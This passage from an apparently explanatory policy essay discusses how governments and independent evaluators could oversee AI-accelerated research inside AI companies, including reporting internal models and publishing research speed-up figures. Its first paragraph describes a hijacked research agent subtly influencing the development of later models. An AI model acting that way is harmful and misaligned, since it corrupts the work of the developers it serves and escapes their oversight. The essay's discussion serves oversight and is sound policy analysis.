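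Sarma and colleagues give a second reason for governments to look inside AI companies. Research agents have a trusted insider's access to a company's code, data and models, so an attacker who took control of one could subtly influence the development of later models. A report on how many agents a company runs, and what those agents can access, would therefore be useful to security officials even if AI were not accelerating research.

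Reporting to a government also compromises secrecy less than publishing does. Clymer and colleagues want developers to tell their home governments quickly about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models that only staff use. When they wrote, the American and British institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to track internal ones. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing internal models continuously and interviewing technical staff, and add that a government may need new legal powers to respond in time.

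### Secrecy and the need to check

Anthropic's case for redacting METR's report is strongest for training methods, but even a single number can help a competitor. If a company revealed that its agents had doubled the speed of its research, others would learn that it was worth moving more of their compute to agents. Publishing the number could then speed up the process the thresholds are supposed to control.

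That concern is much weaker once a number is public, as METR's estimate of about 2 now is. The information also loses commercial value over time. A year-old figure for the share of compute that went to agents would be of limited use to a competitor, but outsiders could use it to check whether the company's claims at the time were accurate.

An evaluator or a government agency needs the full record, including training methods, to judge what caused a speed-up. The public mainly needs to know whether the company has crossed its own threshold, how it determined this, and whether anyone independent agrees. Every three months, a developer could publish a range for its speed-up, the method it used to identify the cause, and the evaluator's verdict, without describing any techniques.

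Under this arrangement, the public would still have to trust the evaluator, as it now has to trust METR. Two evaluators working separately from the same records would make that easier, especially if they had to publish any disagreement. A government that held the full record could also become a target for spies, so it would need security at least as good as the companies' own. The risk of spying is a reason to limit how many people hold the most sensitive details, but a poor reason to withhold a speed-up factor, which contains no instructions for building anything.
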